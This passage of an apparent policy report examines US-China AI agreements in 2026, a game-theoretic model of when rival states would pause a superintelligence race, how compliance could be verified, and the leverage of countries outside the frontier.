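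The most specific claim came the next day from Bessent, who told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two descriptions he gave of the agreement, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose and destroyed a single truck by itself would break the agreement under the first description but perhaps not under the second. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

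| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue, next session by November | AI Dialogue, next session in November | One session in September; the next was still due on 17 November |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | No public rules on what to report or who answers |
| Testing models before release | Bessent expected an exchange of methods | Not in Xinhua's lists of results | No published methods |
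| "Minimum guardrails" | In press reports from Shenzhen | Not in Xinhua's account | No published content |
| Military AI | Humans involved; no autonomy for major actions | Only a general call for human control | No published definition or means of checking |

The published terms include no penalties or inspections, and no limit on how capable a model may become. The two countries made a clearer statement on military AI in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting. Bessent's version covers far more weapons, but only one government has described it. It would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, and neither would Anthropic's limits.

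Still, the two rivals reached some agreement in the same week that Washington restricted the renting of AI chips to Chinese companies. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which may explain how they reached it. A phone line doesn't slow AI development in either country, and exchanging testing methods might help developers in both. The two governments cooperated where it didn't slow them down, and it is unclear from these agreements whether they would accept anything that did.

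Even the measures that require little of either country depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What China is competing for

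Bessent has described the stakes in almost the same terms as the argument for racing. In June he said the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth (2026), *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)). But after Shenzhen he said China was "probably many years behind" in making its own AI chips. If he is right about the chips, China is unlikely to pull away soon.

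China's published plans describe a broader contest. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion). Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI in areas such as industry, science, consumer goods and public services. It sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Neither plan sets a date for superintelligence. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has therefore described China as running several AI races at once.

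These plans fit Jeffrey Ding's view that adoption matters more than invention. If he is right, an American policy aimed only at keeping the best model could neglect the more important contest over adoption.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that there is little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence and that American talk of such a race is dangerous. A similar mistake occurred in the 1960 presidential campaign, when John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States was well ahead, but by then fear of the gap had helped to justify a large American build-up.

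The stated goals of some Chinese companies count against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. DeepSeek also says it wants to build AGI. If the Chinese government wanted a secret crash programme, it would not put it in a public plan. China's modest aims may also partly reflect its shortage of chips, and Beijing might aim higher if it had as much compute as the United States.

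But China's public actions are hard to reconcile with an all-out race. It left American chips in storage, and its companies publish many of their best models, which lets Americans study them. It has also sought influence abroad, forming AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators claimed that these partnerships had frightened Washington into asking for the AI talks. They were probably boasting, but the claim shows that they see partnerships as a sign of who is winning.

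### When self-interest favours a pause

If China is not yet racing to superintelligence, the US and Chinese governments might agree not to start. A model published by Roussel and colleagues in May 2026 shows when each government would want to keep such an agreement even if it cared only about its own interests.

The players are two states, one of which may be ahead. Each can race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so it causes no catastrophe if it wins, but it is more likely to lose to a rival that races.

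Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and a catastrophe costs both states C, whichever of them caused it. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner. A state's expected payoff is

P × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − P) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here P is the state's chance of winning, s is its chance of keeping control if it wins, and r is its rival's chance of keeping control if the rival wins. Each of s and r is 1 if the state it describes pauses and 0.85 if that state races.

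A state whose rival is pausing does best to pause too if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

In this condition, s is 0.85, and L is the state's chance of losing if both behave the same way. B measures how much racing helps. It equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, even a slight advantage nearly decides the race.

The table gives the expected payoffs for two equally capable states at three values of C, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If one state races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%.

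| What the two states do | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 each | 0.50 each | 0.50 each |
| One races alone | racer 0.57, other 0.06 | racer 0.33, other −0.19 | racer −0.53, other −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 each | −0.03 each | −1.08 each |

At C = 1, when a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, each state races whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause. At C = 3, each prefers to match the other, so a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to pause. At C = 10, each pauses even if the other races. The best strategy changes from racing to matching at C = 1.59, and from matching to pausing at C = 8.86.

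Agreement is harder when one state is well ahead. If C stays at 3 and the United States has an 80% chance of winning when both race or both pause, the United States does best to pause whatever China does. But if the United States pauses, China can raise its own chance of winning from 20% to 53% by racing, so it races. Both states would keep to a joint pause only if C were at least 3.14, about twice the level that equal rivals need. In this model, American chip limits could make the United States more willing to pause but give China more reason to race.

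A promise to share the benefits instead lowers the required C. If the loser could expect half the value of winning (W = 0.5), it would fall from 3.14 to about 1.1. Like the windfall clause, though, the promise might be hard to enforce.

The "pause" in the model has fewer drawbacks than a real moratorium. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without any risk. The payoff of 0.50 reflects each state's even chance of being the one that does. A real pause might delay the benefits for decades and still leave some danger at the end. The model also has each state choose only once, whereas real governments could abandon a pause at any time.

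The decision depends on how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising. They cite the more than 30,000 people who signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month halt, President Biden's order on AI safety, and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks in Britain that year. Their examples of government action end in 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. His wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" suggests that he would rate the harm from a catastrophe fairly low. Xi talks more about human control, but he has not yet had to give up anything for it.

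### What inspectors could check

Roussel and colleagues discuss verification (ways to check that the other side is keeping its promise) only in a footnote. Verification matters most in the C = 3 case, where a state needs to be at least 48% confident that its rival will pause.

Large data centres are the easiest to find. An H200 chip uses about 700 watts, and perhaps twice that with cooling and other equipment. A site with 100,000 of them would draw about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. Satellite images can show the buildings, the cooling equipment and the power lines. But the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3 would draw only about 3 megawatts, which is normal for a data centre. The limit also gets harder to enforce as training methods improve. If the compute needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, training that takes 100,000 chips today would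 take about 11,000 in two years.

Inspectors could count chips at the factories that make them. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent. For 13 years, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could watch the factories in Taiwan that package most advanced AI chips, but they would also need access to China's own chip factories. If American export limits have encouraged China to build more of these factories, the limits have made the world's chips harder to count. The count would also miss chips that smugglers have already moved.

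It is harder to tell what a chip is doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to see whether the records matched the snapshots. They could check a random sample of chips. If 5% of the chips at a site were doing forbidden training, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The method would work only at sites the inspectors know about, and both governments would have to trust the chips that save the snapshots.

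Some AI technology leaves inspectors almost nothing to examine. A researcher can carry a better training method in memory, and a finished model the size of V3 fits on a portable drive. Military AI may be the hardest to inspect. A drone that waits for a human's approval can look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the need for approval overnight. Bessent's understanding with China is therefore among the hardest kinds of AI agreement to verify. It may still be useful, because a promise gives officers and officials a reason to object if their government starts to break it.

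Inspecting data centres would be more practical, but neither government has publicly proposed letting the other in. They might start by exchanging lists of large sites and comparing them with satellite photographs. The lists would reveal little that spies don't already know, and a missing site would be an early warning.

### Countries without frontier models

Most countries fare worse in the moratorium model than the two players do. They can't win the race, but they would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone. Their best hope is that whoever wins is careful and shares the benefits.

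Other countries also depend on the United States and China in the meantime. A company in Kenya that uses an American model through the internet could lose access if Washington or the developer cut it off. It could instead download a Chinese open-weight model, which nobody can take back. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with such models. The company would still need chips to run the model, most likely American ones, and might wait a long time for a better model if China stopped publishing them. Using both countries' models would give it some protection if either country stopped supplying them.

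Several governments are trying to build their own AI capacity. In 2025 Switzerland's public universities released Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Apertus required about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Apertus was still well behind the frontier, so a middle-sized country can afford the compute for a respectable model but lack the expertise and data to make it one of the best.

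The European Union announced plans in 2025 for up to five AI "gigafactories", with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than the 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported in storage in Hong Kong. Europe would also have to buy most of its chips from American companies. Such projects can keep public services running during a dispute and train people to understand the technology, but they won't make Europe a third competitor for superintelligence.

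Other countries have more leverage over hardware and markets. The supply chain depends on ASML's machines, Taiwan's factories, and the South Korean companies that make most of the fast memory in AI chips. The United Arab Emirates used its money and energy to attract a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, announced during Trump's visit in May 2025. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue under its AI Act. At Anthropic's mid-2026 revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion, far more than the company stood to lose in its contract with the Pentagon.

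This leverage is hard to use against an ally. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, so the machines have given the Netherlands less influence over Washington than Washington has had over their sale. Taiwan is in a worse position because it relies on the United States for its defence. It had no seat at the Shenzhen meeting, where Trump said, according to Xinhua, that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence".

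Countries in the chip supply chain might have more influence if they offered to help with verification. ASML knows where it has installed its machines, TSMC knows how many chips it has made, and South Korean companies know how much memory they have sold. Their governments could give Washington and Beijing the same figures, which each might trust more than the other's. Whichever side disliked the figures might retaliate, so the governments would be safer providing them together. The figures would leave out Chinese-made chips, but they would cover most of the compute that the United States and its companies own, which Beijing would most want to check.
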